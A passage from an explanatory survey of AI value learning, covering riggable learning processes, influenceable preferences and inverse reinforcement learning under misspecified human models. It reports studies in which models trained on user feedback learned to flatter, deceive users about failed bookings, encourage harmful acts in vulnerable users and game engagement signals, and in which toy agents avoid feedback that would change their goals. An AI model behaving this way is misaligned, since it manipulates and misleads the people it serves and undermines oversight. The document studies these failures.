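The rule is still influenceable when the parents' answers are independent, though this is less obvious because the odds are the same whichever parent the child asks. Suppose that some fact about the world did settle the right career, and consider a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is right. That certainty is justified only if banking is right in every world where she gives this answer, including this one. But the same argument applied to the father makes medicine right in this world, which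 is a contradiction.

A designer therefore can't tell whether a rule is safe just by reading it, because its safety also depends on what the agent believes people would say.

### Why unriggable is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show a weakness of unriggability. A coin flip decides which side the agent plays. If the agent plays white, its reward is 1 when white wins, and if it plays black, its reward is 1 when black wins. Before the flip, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a 50% chance whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But the agent presses it, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

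They also proved that any unriggable process matches some uninfluenceable one, as long as the set of possible environments is large enough. The two have the same average reward function after every history, so the same policies are optimal for both. However, the reward functions that the match requires can be strange. Let R_B be the banker's reward function and R_D the doctor's. When the parents answer independently, the matching process uses ½R_B + ½R_D in a world where they disagree, and 3/2 R_B − ½R_D in a world where both would say "banker". A child who has heard "banker" from one parent thinks these worlds equally likely, so the two reward functions average to R_B, as they should. But in the second world, the child's supposed true goal penalizes success in medicine, which neither parent suggested.

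The chess player also has an equivalent of this kind. It behaves exactly like a Bayesian learner, but that learner would be learning about an artefact of the algebra. So satisfying conservation of expected evidence doesn't show that an agent is learning anything its designer cares about.

### Throwing reward away

Riggable processes can lead to worse behavior. Suppose the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. Asking the father is then better under both rewards, since it gives a banker's reward of 10 instead of 9 and a doctor's reward of 1 instead of 0. But the child still asks the mother, because this leads to a banker's reward of 9, while asking the father leads to a doctor's reward of 1.

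An agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way. Armstrong and colleagues proved that, for any riggable process, you can replace the reward functions and keep the structure of the process so that the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty.

They then trained agents on a four-by-three grid. Money lies just north of the starting square and a stethoscope just south. The father is one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money is worth 10 to a banker, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every move, including the last, subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Before asking either parent, an agent gives each career a 50% chance. They treat the mother's answer as correct and compare a standard agent, which adopts the first answer it hears, with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever the mother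 would say.

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | True reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
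| The parents agree | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but still has to walk over and hear it, because only the spoken answer changes its goal. In the second row it knows that either parent would tell it to be a doctor, so it avoids them both and keeps its 50% chance of being a banker. The agent in *Cake, or death!* avoided its programmer for the same reason.

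In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. Half the time the parents agree, which does no harm. The other half, it collects the wrong item and gets −0.3, which brings the average down to 2.45. The loss comes from picking the more convenient of two sources that the agent's rule treats as interchangeable. It doesn't come from pushing the answer towards banking, because this process is unriggable.

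### The counterfactual repair and its costs

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the method with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. But if it is told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own message, because that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

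To apply this to a learning process ρ, the designer chooses a default policy π and defines

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

For each environment, the agent works out which histories the default policy would have produced and applies the original rule to those. Its actual actions now affect the result only by giving the agent evidence about the environment.

The default policy determines which parent's answer counts as the true one. On the grid, the default is to walk east, which leads to the mother, so her answer counts. If the default had been to walk west, the father's answer would have been correct, and the standard agent would have done well by asking him. The 2.45 figure therefore measures the agent against a standard that the designer picked.

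The agent also has to estimate what would have happened in a world that never existed, which is simple with four possible environments but hard with real people. Someone still has to define "asking" and "parent" so that the agent can't satisfy the definitions in an unintended way, and the paper does not solve this problem.

The most serious drawback, which Armstrong and colleagues concede in their conclusion, is that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, but people often want AI systems to learn their values because they expect to get things wrong at first. The paper suggests looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to specify and correct, but doesn't offer one.

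Another fix avoids the counterfactual reasoning by adding a correction to the reward function after each action, so that the expected reward function never shifts. But this guarantees only unriggability, and it can produce the same odd goals as the matching theorem, in which the agent treats success under one candidate reward function as a loss.

Neither condition guarantees that the goal is good. A process that always selects "maximise the amount of smiling" is uninfluenceable, since nothing the agent does can change the goal, but an agent with this goal would still have a reason to drug people.

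### What this asks of a hand-written rule

Christiano asked why a hand-written updating rule would be easier to specify than a Bayesian model. The 2020 results make such a rule look harder to write than it did in 2016. For example, a rule might ignore a witness until the agent is 99% sure that the witness is honest, and then accept whatever they say. An agent that is 98% sure and expects an inconvenient answer then has a reason to stop investigating, even though the rule looks cautious. To prevent this, the designer has to check the rule against every policy the agent could follow, using the agent's own beliefs about how people would respond.

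An uninfluenceable rule needs most of the parts of Bayesian value learning: a prior over environments, facts that settle the reward function, and a link between those facts and what the agent observes. The designer can leave out one difficult part, the account of how a person's values produce their behaviour. If the right career is by definition whatever the mother would have said, the designer doesn't have to model whether she is rational or what she really wants for her child. That definition is much easier to write than a theory of human error, but it works only by treating her errors as correct, so the agent will carry out her answer even if she would have given it carelessly.

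### When the preferences themselves change

Uninfluenceable learning assumes there is a fixed answer to protect from the agent. The strongest reason to drop this assumption is that people's preferences change, and AI systems can change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which request to respect. If it is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well.

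The formal model extends the Markov decision process. Besides the state of the world s, it includes the person's cognitive state θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can change both, with probabilities given by T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ. If no policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach, the model alone doesn't determine what the system should do.

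For example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first he dislikes them, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom each further one is worth +100. A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them comes out ahead by the third step, so it converts him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such cases and find a flaw in each of them. Five of the eight show the range:

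| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| The person at the end | The system converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and draws him back if he changes his mind |
| The person as they would have been without the system | The system can't help anyone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, and may still influence them badly |
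| Every self the person could become, each of whom must be at least as well off as if the system did nothing | Often the system may only do nothing, as in Bob's case |

The fourth objective closely resembles the counterfactual repair, with doing nothing as the default policy. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows its weakness. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy, and he won't pursue it unless his assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An assistant that judges everything by the preferences Derek would have had if it had done nothing will push him to become a poet and to remain one. The assistant can't alter its target, but it still changes Derek for the worse.

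Forbidding influence isn't a satisfactory answer either, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots in order to change. Making the system short-sighted isn't satisfactory because a recommender that looks only one step ahead will show clickbait without accounting for the later loss of trust.

These examples assume that the system already knows every reward function and how each action would change the person. The difficulty remains even with nothing left to infer, so a different updating rule would not solve it. A Bayesian system can infer from evidence how someone's preferences respond to events, but it can't learn from the same evidence which of those preferences it ought to serve. A designer has to decide that under any approach. Changing preferences are therefore a good reason to stop assuming a single fixed reward function, but not to give up the prior, the human model or Bayesian updating.

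### Training language models on user feedback

A designer who trains a system directly on people's ratings makes this decision implicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training on human comparisons is closest to judging by the person's final evaluation, because people rate a response after it has affected them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training can produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards the responses that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings they tried:

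- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for acting on a harmful urge, such as using drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.
- In a booking task, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
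- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

These are different failures. Only the advice setting closely resembles Bob's case, because there the model earns better ratings by changing what the user decides to do. Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the model tells the user what they already want to hear. In the booking setting, it hides a fact the user needs to rate it properly. A learner with an explicit human model could in principle allow for this by giving little weight to praise from users who can't see whether the booking went through. The experiments didn't include such a learner, so they don't show whether one would have done better.

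When only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to single them out from their background descriptions and gave nearly everyone else sound advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed little difference after training, and none when 2% of users were vulnerable.

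Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying and instead steered people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

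Later work found that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on versions of three of these settings. Half of the simulated users would reward harmful responses. Larger models exploited these users less in therapy conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but more in advice and political conversations (+0.81 and +0.72).

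Part of the explanation was that the therapy prompt told the model to act as a therapist, which made larger models more careful. Larger models were also better at noticing from a user's writing style when the user wanted validation. Safety training also mattered, since two models with 7 billion parameters that lacked it exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that models could earn high ratings harmlessly, for instance by asking the user questions, so training on ratings can lead to manipulation but doesn't have to.

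These users were all simulated, but Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real ones in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji, then trained the chatbot partly on those predictions, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving the heart predictions a small weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

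People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the small weight and 2.8% with the large one. It sometimes said goodbye on every turn, though Han and colleagues saw this only with the large weight. This failure is much milder than encouraging drug use, but it has the same cause, since the chatbot learned to elicit the reaction without providing what the reaction was supposed to indicate.

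A more serious case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released the update. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Because the update changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

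Human feedback doesn't always favour flattery, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements between AI responses. In one, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

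The results also depended on who judged the responses. When users made unfounded moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points. But annotators recruited across five countries for a study of diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training. This finding is relevant to a distinction Williams and colleagues draw between users and paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas a model that users rate can use the information it has about each of them.

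## Inferring what a procrastinator wants: wrong models and undetermined values

Even if a person's values never change and an AI system can't influence them, the system can fail to infer them from behaviour. Its model of the person may be wrong (misspecification), or different values may fit everything the person would ever do (unidentifiability). Steinhardt and Evans use the example of Alice, who puts off a task until the last possible day, to show how badly inference can fail when the model is wrong.

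### Alice's nine days

Alice has nine days to do something tedious, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or waits. Working gives her a reward of −1, and she later receives a reward R for finishing, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. If R is below 1, the task isn't worth the work to her. An IRL system has to estimate R from her choices. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

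People often leave tasks until the last minute even when they care about them. A perfectly rational person would never do this. Waiting gains nothing, so they would either work on the first day or not at all.

Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on Alice's choices with two models of human behavior. In the first, her choices are optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise. The second also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person gives sharply less weight to anything that isn't immediate.

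Hyperbolic discounting can produce procrastination. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. The work itself is worth −1 to her, and finishing it brings a reward worth 2.4 the next day. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2. Working tomorrow looks better, at −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3, so she waits. The next day she faces the same comparison and waits again. On the last day she can only choose between 0.2 and nothing, so she works.

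Under the noisy-optimality model, Alice's six days of waiting make it very likely that she doesn't care about the task. The model predicts exactly this behavior from someone who doesn't care, whereas someone who cares is never more likely to wait than to work, and so has at most a 1 in 64 chance of waiting six times in a row. An assistant that acted on this conclusion might cancel the task.

When Alice works on day nine, the estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it started. The model now fits her whole record with a high level of noise, and very noisy choices carry little information about values. The model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

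That model does better because its designers knew which bias to include. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated how long the work would take. A system that explained this by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

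A system that merely imitated Alice would avoid false conclusions about R because it wouldn't estimate R. But if she asked it to handle her next paper, it would leave the work until the last day. It would also need some of the same assumptions as IRL. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who reflexively hits back at an attacker. Anyone learning values or a policy from a video of this has to decide whether to count the blow as the pilot's choice.

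### Why good predictions can come with wrong values

Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring work for its own sake will predict 99% of the days correctly. A system that models the goal could predict all 100, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that a small error in its model of how the work leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99%.

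The same thing can happen to a Bayesian learner. Suppose it considers two hypotheses. The first is that the person enjoys boring work and has a 99% chance of doing it each day. The second includes the goal and predicts day 100 with certainty, but understates the person's persistence, giving only a 90% chance of work on each earlier day. The probability of the whole record is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037, under the first hypothesis and 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003, under the second. If the learner starts with both equally likely, it ends up favouring the wrong account of the person's values by about 125 to 1. A second project of the same kind would raise the odds above 15,000 to 1.

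Bayesian posteriors generally behave like this when every candidate model is wrong. Given many independent observations, and under fairly mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidate M with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

D(p* ‖ p_M) = Σ_x p*(x) log [p*(x) / p_M(x)]

Here p*(x) is the true probability of behaviour x and p_M(x) is the probability that the candidate assigns to it. Each observation multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that observation. On average, the logarithm of this ratio equals the difference between their divergences, so the odds in favour of the closer candidate grow exponentially. But the divergence measures only how well a candidate predicts behaviour. The closest candidate can have entirely wrong values, and more data then makes the learner more confident in them.

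The details of real behaviour may reveal the goal. Someone studying for an exam reads what is on the syllabus, which a person who simply enjoyed studying would have no reason to do. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable, but they cite a precedent from language modelling, where models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built around the tree structure that linguistic theory assigns to sentences.

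The wrong account in the 99-day example predicts that the person would carry on with the boring work even if a shortcut to the goal appeared, so a shortcut would show that the account is wrong. An imitator trained on the 99 days would probably carry on too. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a long-term smoker whose case no such test would settle. He would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health effects or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly across a wide range of situations. People reject it because of what they know about addiction, which is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

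### The easy goal inference problem

In 2015 Christiano described a version of the problem without the practical obstacles, which he called the easy goal inference problem. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was wide open even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

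The table already predicts the person perfectly, so better prediction can't help. A system that followed it would imitate the person exactly and make decisions no better than theirs. To do better, a system has to know which of the person's actions are mistakes, and only the human model can provide that information. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

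Christiano didn't think writing an error model would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. The usual machine learning methods can't find one either, because they select models for accuracy, and a model can predict a decision accurately without separating the good part from the bad part. In narrow tasks such as driving somewhere, people are close enough to rational that a simple error model works. He doubted that a simple error model would also work for designing a city or running a company.

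This is the main limitation of policy-level learning as well as IRL. Imitation avoids the need for an error model by dropping the concept of a mistake, so it provides no definition of doing better than the person being copied.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a formal version of this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

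For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner makes the two compatible. Let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the policy places no restriction on the values.

Alice's behaviour shows how the construction works. All of the following accounts predict that she will wait for eight days and then work:

| How Alice chooses | What she values | What an assistant serving these values would do |
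|---|---|---|
| She discounts hyperbolically | Finishing is worth 2.4 and working costs 1 | Help her to finish early |
| She waits until the last day whatever she values | Nothing | Anything at all |
| She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Waiting on days 1 to 8 and working on day 9 are worth 1 each, and everything else is worth 0 | Make sure that she waits until day 9 |
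| She discounts hyperbolically but gets every comparison backwards | Finishing is worth −2.4 and working is worth 1 | Stop her from finishing |

If each of these accounts covers every situation Alice might face, nothing she does can distinguish them. This is worse than the ambiguity Ng and Russell found, where the learner at least knows that the person acts optimally and can learn more by watching them in other environments.

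When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair gives the policy π, and this takes only a short extra instruction, so K(π) can't be much larger than K(p, R). But given π, a few lines of code can build the planner that always outputs π and pair it with a reward of zero, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than this useless one. The account in which Alice takes the highest immediate reward is about as simple, for the same reason.

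The reversed account has a similar complexity to the original. If the planner −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so adding two minus signs to a program for the original pair gives an account of the same policy in which the person has exactly the opposite values. Measures of complexity that include running time don't remove the problem.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like negation are short. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account of a real person is much more complex than the useless ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle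 questions about rationality on which people disagree, sometimes even with themselves.

Yet people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and think a small number might be enough. One candidate, which Steinhardt and Evans mention, is that people's choices reflect their values better when they spend more time and effort on the decision.

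Examining how a person makes decisions might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player whose bet has two possible explanations. She may want her opponent's money and judge his hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and judge his hand by how confident he seems. Someone could tell which is true by examining the algorithm she uses, but only if they already knew what its parts meant.

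The theorem doesn't favour non-Bayesian methods. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

which is undefined until someone supplies P(p), a prior over planners. The data can't supply it, and nor can a different updating rule. Any method that claims to recover a person's values has to get this information from somewhere, and the Bayesian approach at least gives it an explicit place.

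The ambiguity doesn't affect an imitator, because it only has to reproduce Alice's behaviour, and every account in the table predicts the same behaviour. But imitation gives no grounds for preferring the account in which Alice would welcome some help.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and then added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the person's rewards are known for some of the tasks, so the system can learn the person's biases from those. The second is that the person is close to optimal, so the system starts from an optimal planner and adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

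They tested both versions on small grid mazes with twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator, including hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners and agents with too much or too little confidence in their moves. Half of the twelve also chose noisily. They scored each method by the share of the possible reward that a system would earn by planning with the rewards it had inferred. Assuming perfect rationality gave an average score of 67%, and assuming noisy rationality gave 80%. Learning the planner gave 90% with some known rewards and 86% without them. The gain from learning with some known rewards, compared with assuming noisy rationality, was largest for noisy hyperbolic discounters. For those who, like Alice, don't foresee their own procrastination, the score rose from 77% to 98.5%.

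However, all of these systems used a neural network that only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, an exact planner that assumed near-optimality earned 98%, while the learned planners earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. But the exact planner earned only 9% when the same demonstrator chose noisily, so its advantage depended on having the right model.

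Their results also contain a clear demonstration that prediction and values can come apart. They checked how well each system predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls of the maze had moved. For the perfectly rational demonstrator, the results were:

| System | Actions predicted correctly | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimality | 26% | 98% |
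| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from an optimal planner | 64% | 89% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, with no assumption of near-optimality | 72% | 3% |

Of the three systems, the one with the fewest assumptions predicted the demonstrator's actions best but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. A designer who compared them on prediction alone would therefore have chosen the worst one. High accuracy is difficult for any system in these mazes because several actions are often equally good.

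A bias can even make values easier to infer, if the learner models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), rewards of different sizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole wherever the larger reward is, so an observer can't learn the reward's location from their choice. An optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward, so the observer can infer where it is.

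Mistaken beliefs raise the same problem as biases. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes the person knew this will infer that they wanted a walk. Even a fully rational person's choices reveal beliefs and values only in combination, so a learner has to assume something about one to infer the other. Several reward functions can explain the same choices, which Rawat and Rust's 2026 survey of inferring beliefs and values from behaviour still lists as a basic challenge for economics and machine learning. In the maze experiments, learning from data helped little with false beliefs. For the overconfident demonstrators, who underestimated the chance that a move would go wrong, the system with some known rewards did slightly worse than the better of the two standard assumptions.

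### How much error inference can tolerate

No human model will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct values. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this mathematically. Let g be the true link from a person's reward function R* to their policy, and let f be the link that the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function R_h that satisfies

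f(R_h) = g(R*)

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats an inference as either right or wrong, for instance by whether R_h and R* rank all policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces this binary test with a distance that ranges from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that the rankings match, and at 0.5 the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

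| What the learner has slightly wrong | What the theorems guarantee |
|---|---|
| How noisy the person's choices are | The inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly |
| The person's discount rate | No bound on the error below 0.5 |
| The probabilities with which actions change the world | No bound on the error below 0.5 |
| The policy it observed | No bound on the error below 1 |

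The guarantee for noise is that, if noisy rationality is otherwise the correct model, any error in the assumed noise level β changes how fast the learner updates but not what it eventually concludes. The negative results for the discount rate and the world's probabilities apply even when the learner's error is arbitrarily small.

To illustrate the result for discount rates, suppose a reward function gives a reward of 990 for entering a room and −1,000 for leaving it the next day. To someone with a daily discount factor of 0.99, a visit is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, so these rewards have no effect on what they do. With a discount factor of 0.98, the visit is worth 990 − 980 = 10. If everything else in the person's life is worth about 1, a learner whose estimate of the discount factor is off by 0.01 can get their priorities completely wrong. Multiplying both rewards by a thousand would make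 the error a thousand times larger.

The theorems therefore describe the worst case over all possible reward functions, including some that nobody is likely to have. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding the troublesome ones might restore some guarantees, but the designer would have to be sure that the true one was not among them. They leave open whether similar results hold for hyperbolic discounters. Experiments in *Human irrationality* are more encouraging. They found that wrong models can cause large errors, but that these errors shrink as the models become more accurate.

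Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also considered learners whose human model is correct. Several reward functions may still fit the behaviour. For the standard human models, this ambiguity does no harm if the system uses its inferred reward function in the environment where it learned, but it may do harm in a new one. This weakens the argument that reward functions are worth inferring because they transfer better than policies.

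Watching the person in more than one environment can restore transfer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. It presents a method for choosing the environments where a demonstration would be most informative, and in tests the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. But the method assumes an optimal expert with a known noise level, so it can't separate the person's values from their biases. If the expert is suboptimal, the paper's guarantees hold with an additional error proportional to the shortfall.

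An imitator doesn't estimate a discount rate, so it can't get one wrong, and small errors in the policy it observes need not become large errors about values. But a copied policy transfers badly to new environments.

### Limiting the size of mistakes instead of modelling them

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not use a likelihood. Someone declares, for each demonstrator, an upper limit ε on how much less reward the demonstrator's behaviour earns than the best possible behaviour. The method keeps every reward function under which this loss stays within the limit. With several demonstrators, it keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every demonstrator's limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

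This approach works well for Alice. Suppose each day of delay lowers her utility by 0.01, so waiting until day nine lowers it by 0.08. If finishing is worth 2.4, she could have got at most 1.4 and gets 1.32, a loss of 0.08. If finishing is worth only 0.5, she should never have worked, and working on day nine leaves her with −0.58, a loss of 0.58. A declared limit of 0.1 on the loss rules out 0.5 and keeps every value from 0.98 upwards. Without any theory of why she procrastinates, we can infer that the task is at least roughly worth the work to her, but not how much more than that she values it.

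Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew about only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward function. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A standard likelihood-based method stayed at about 0.55, because it fitted a reward function to the combined behaviour of demonstrators who each missed 19 shortcuts.

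They also tried it on a small language model, with five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The learned scores ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The likelihood-based method averaged 32%.

The method is a reasonable departure from the Bayesian approach because a limit on someone's losses can be much easier to state than a model of their biases. But the limit is itself a normative assumption that we can't check against the data. For Alice, a limit of 0.6 would allow the conclusion that she doesn't care about the task, and a limit below 0.08 would rule out every value of R. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while monitoring the results. The approach suits Alice because she loses little by procrastinating.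 A smoker may lose years of life to his habit, so a realistic limit would be too loose to exclude much.

A reward function that gives everything the same value also passes every test. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a policy already known to be bad. This produces a single estimate that depends on which bad policy the designer picks.

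### Copying someone who is still learning

Most IRL methods assume that a person's policy is fixed, but people are often still finding out what they like. Someone using a film recommender, for example, may try several genres before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from such a person when only the person sees the rewards of their choices.

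Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assumed only that the person's average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which action is best but isn't guaranteed to learn anything more. If someone quickly settles on their favourite dish and orders it every time, their orders don't show how they would rank the others. The researchers proved that for any inference method, there is a learner who meets this assumption and for whom the method's total error about the full reward function grows in proportion to time.

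In this setting, a policy-level method is enough to find the best action. If the situation is the same each time, the observer can predict that the person's last action is the best one. When the person's total loss over T steps is at most f(T), the observer's is at most 1 + f(T). With several situations, the observer copies the person's last action in each, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus f(T). The observer improves as the person does, without needing a prior, reward function or error model.

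An observer can learn more if the person's choices stay noisy in a known way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also considered someone whose estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, but who keeps choosing by the noisy-rationality formula. This person still picks inferior options occasionally, and picks the better ones among them more often. A copier would reproduce these mistakes, but the observer can use them to recover the size of the rewards as well as their order. It does this by counting how often the person chooses each option and inverting the formula, once it fixes the rewards' total.

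Both results require the person's errors to fade or to follow a known formula. If Alice procrastinates on every paper she writes, she satisfies neither condition. Copying her most recent behaviour would preserve the delay, and inverting the noisy-rationality formula would wrongly attribute it to a lack of interest.

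## Approval-directed agents: learning which actions people approve of

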